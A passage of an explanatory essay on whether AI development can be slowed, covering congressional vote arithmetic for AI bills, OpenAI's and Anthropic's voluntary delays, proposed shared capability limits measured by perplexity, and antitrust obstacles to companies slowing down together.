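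A Democratic majority may not be enough to pass AI regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Hickenlooper thought that Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, concludes that the new Congress should pass light rules that Trump might sign. The bills of 2026 will also lapse when the old Congress ends in January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

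Votes like these would be a better test of the influence of rivalry and lobbying than of whether AI is inevitable. If 34 senators, enough to block an override, voted to uphold a veto because they feared China, AI development would continue because of their decision, and later senators could decide differently.

### Companies that slow themselves down

Companies can act on safety without waiting for Congress. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. This delay to one product shows that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue for safety in the middle of a race, but it doesn't show how much revenue a company would give up.

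Anthropic went a little further on 30 November. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued.

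Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each week that Anthropic waits would therefore postpone them by half a day at most. The effect is small because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and its own researchers can keep preparing. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could be badly wrong, but even if the estimate is five times too low, the postponement would be about two weeks.

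This supports one part of the case that AI cannot be stopped, that no company can do much alone. It does not cover a six-week wait by every leading company, which would presumably cause a delay much closer to six weeks. Anthropic's delay has so little effect because of competition from its rivals, and a common rule would therefore do more. Casar made a similar point about voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, telling reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

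On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to a common rule. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2015 Altman had told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so at least his stated view has changed.

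Companies can only comply with a limit that they can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 10%, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. At 20%, its perplexity is 5. Models with lower perplexity predict text better and have generally been more capable.

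Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to manipulate. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His objection is to this particular measure, and other tests might do better, but a company that wanted to evade an agreement would look for ways around any of them.

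The companies also face a legal obstacle to slowing down together. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers usually pay more for less as a result. To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. An explicit deal to limit the capability of new models would be much easier to challenge in court.

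Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have reason to be careful, because an exemption for safety could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out. Companies can still ask Congress together for a law, and if Congress set the limits, they could comply without making any agreement with one another.
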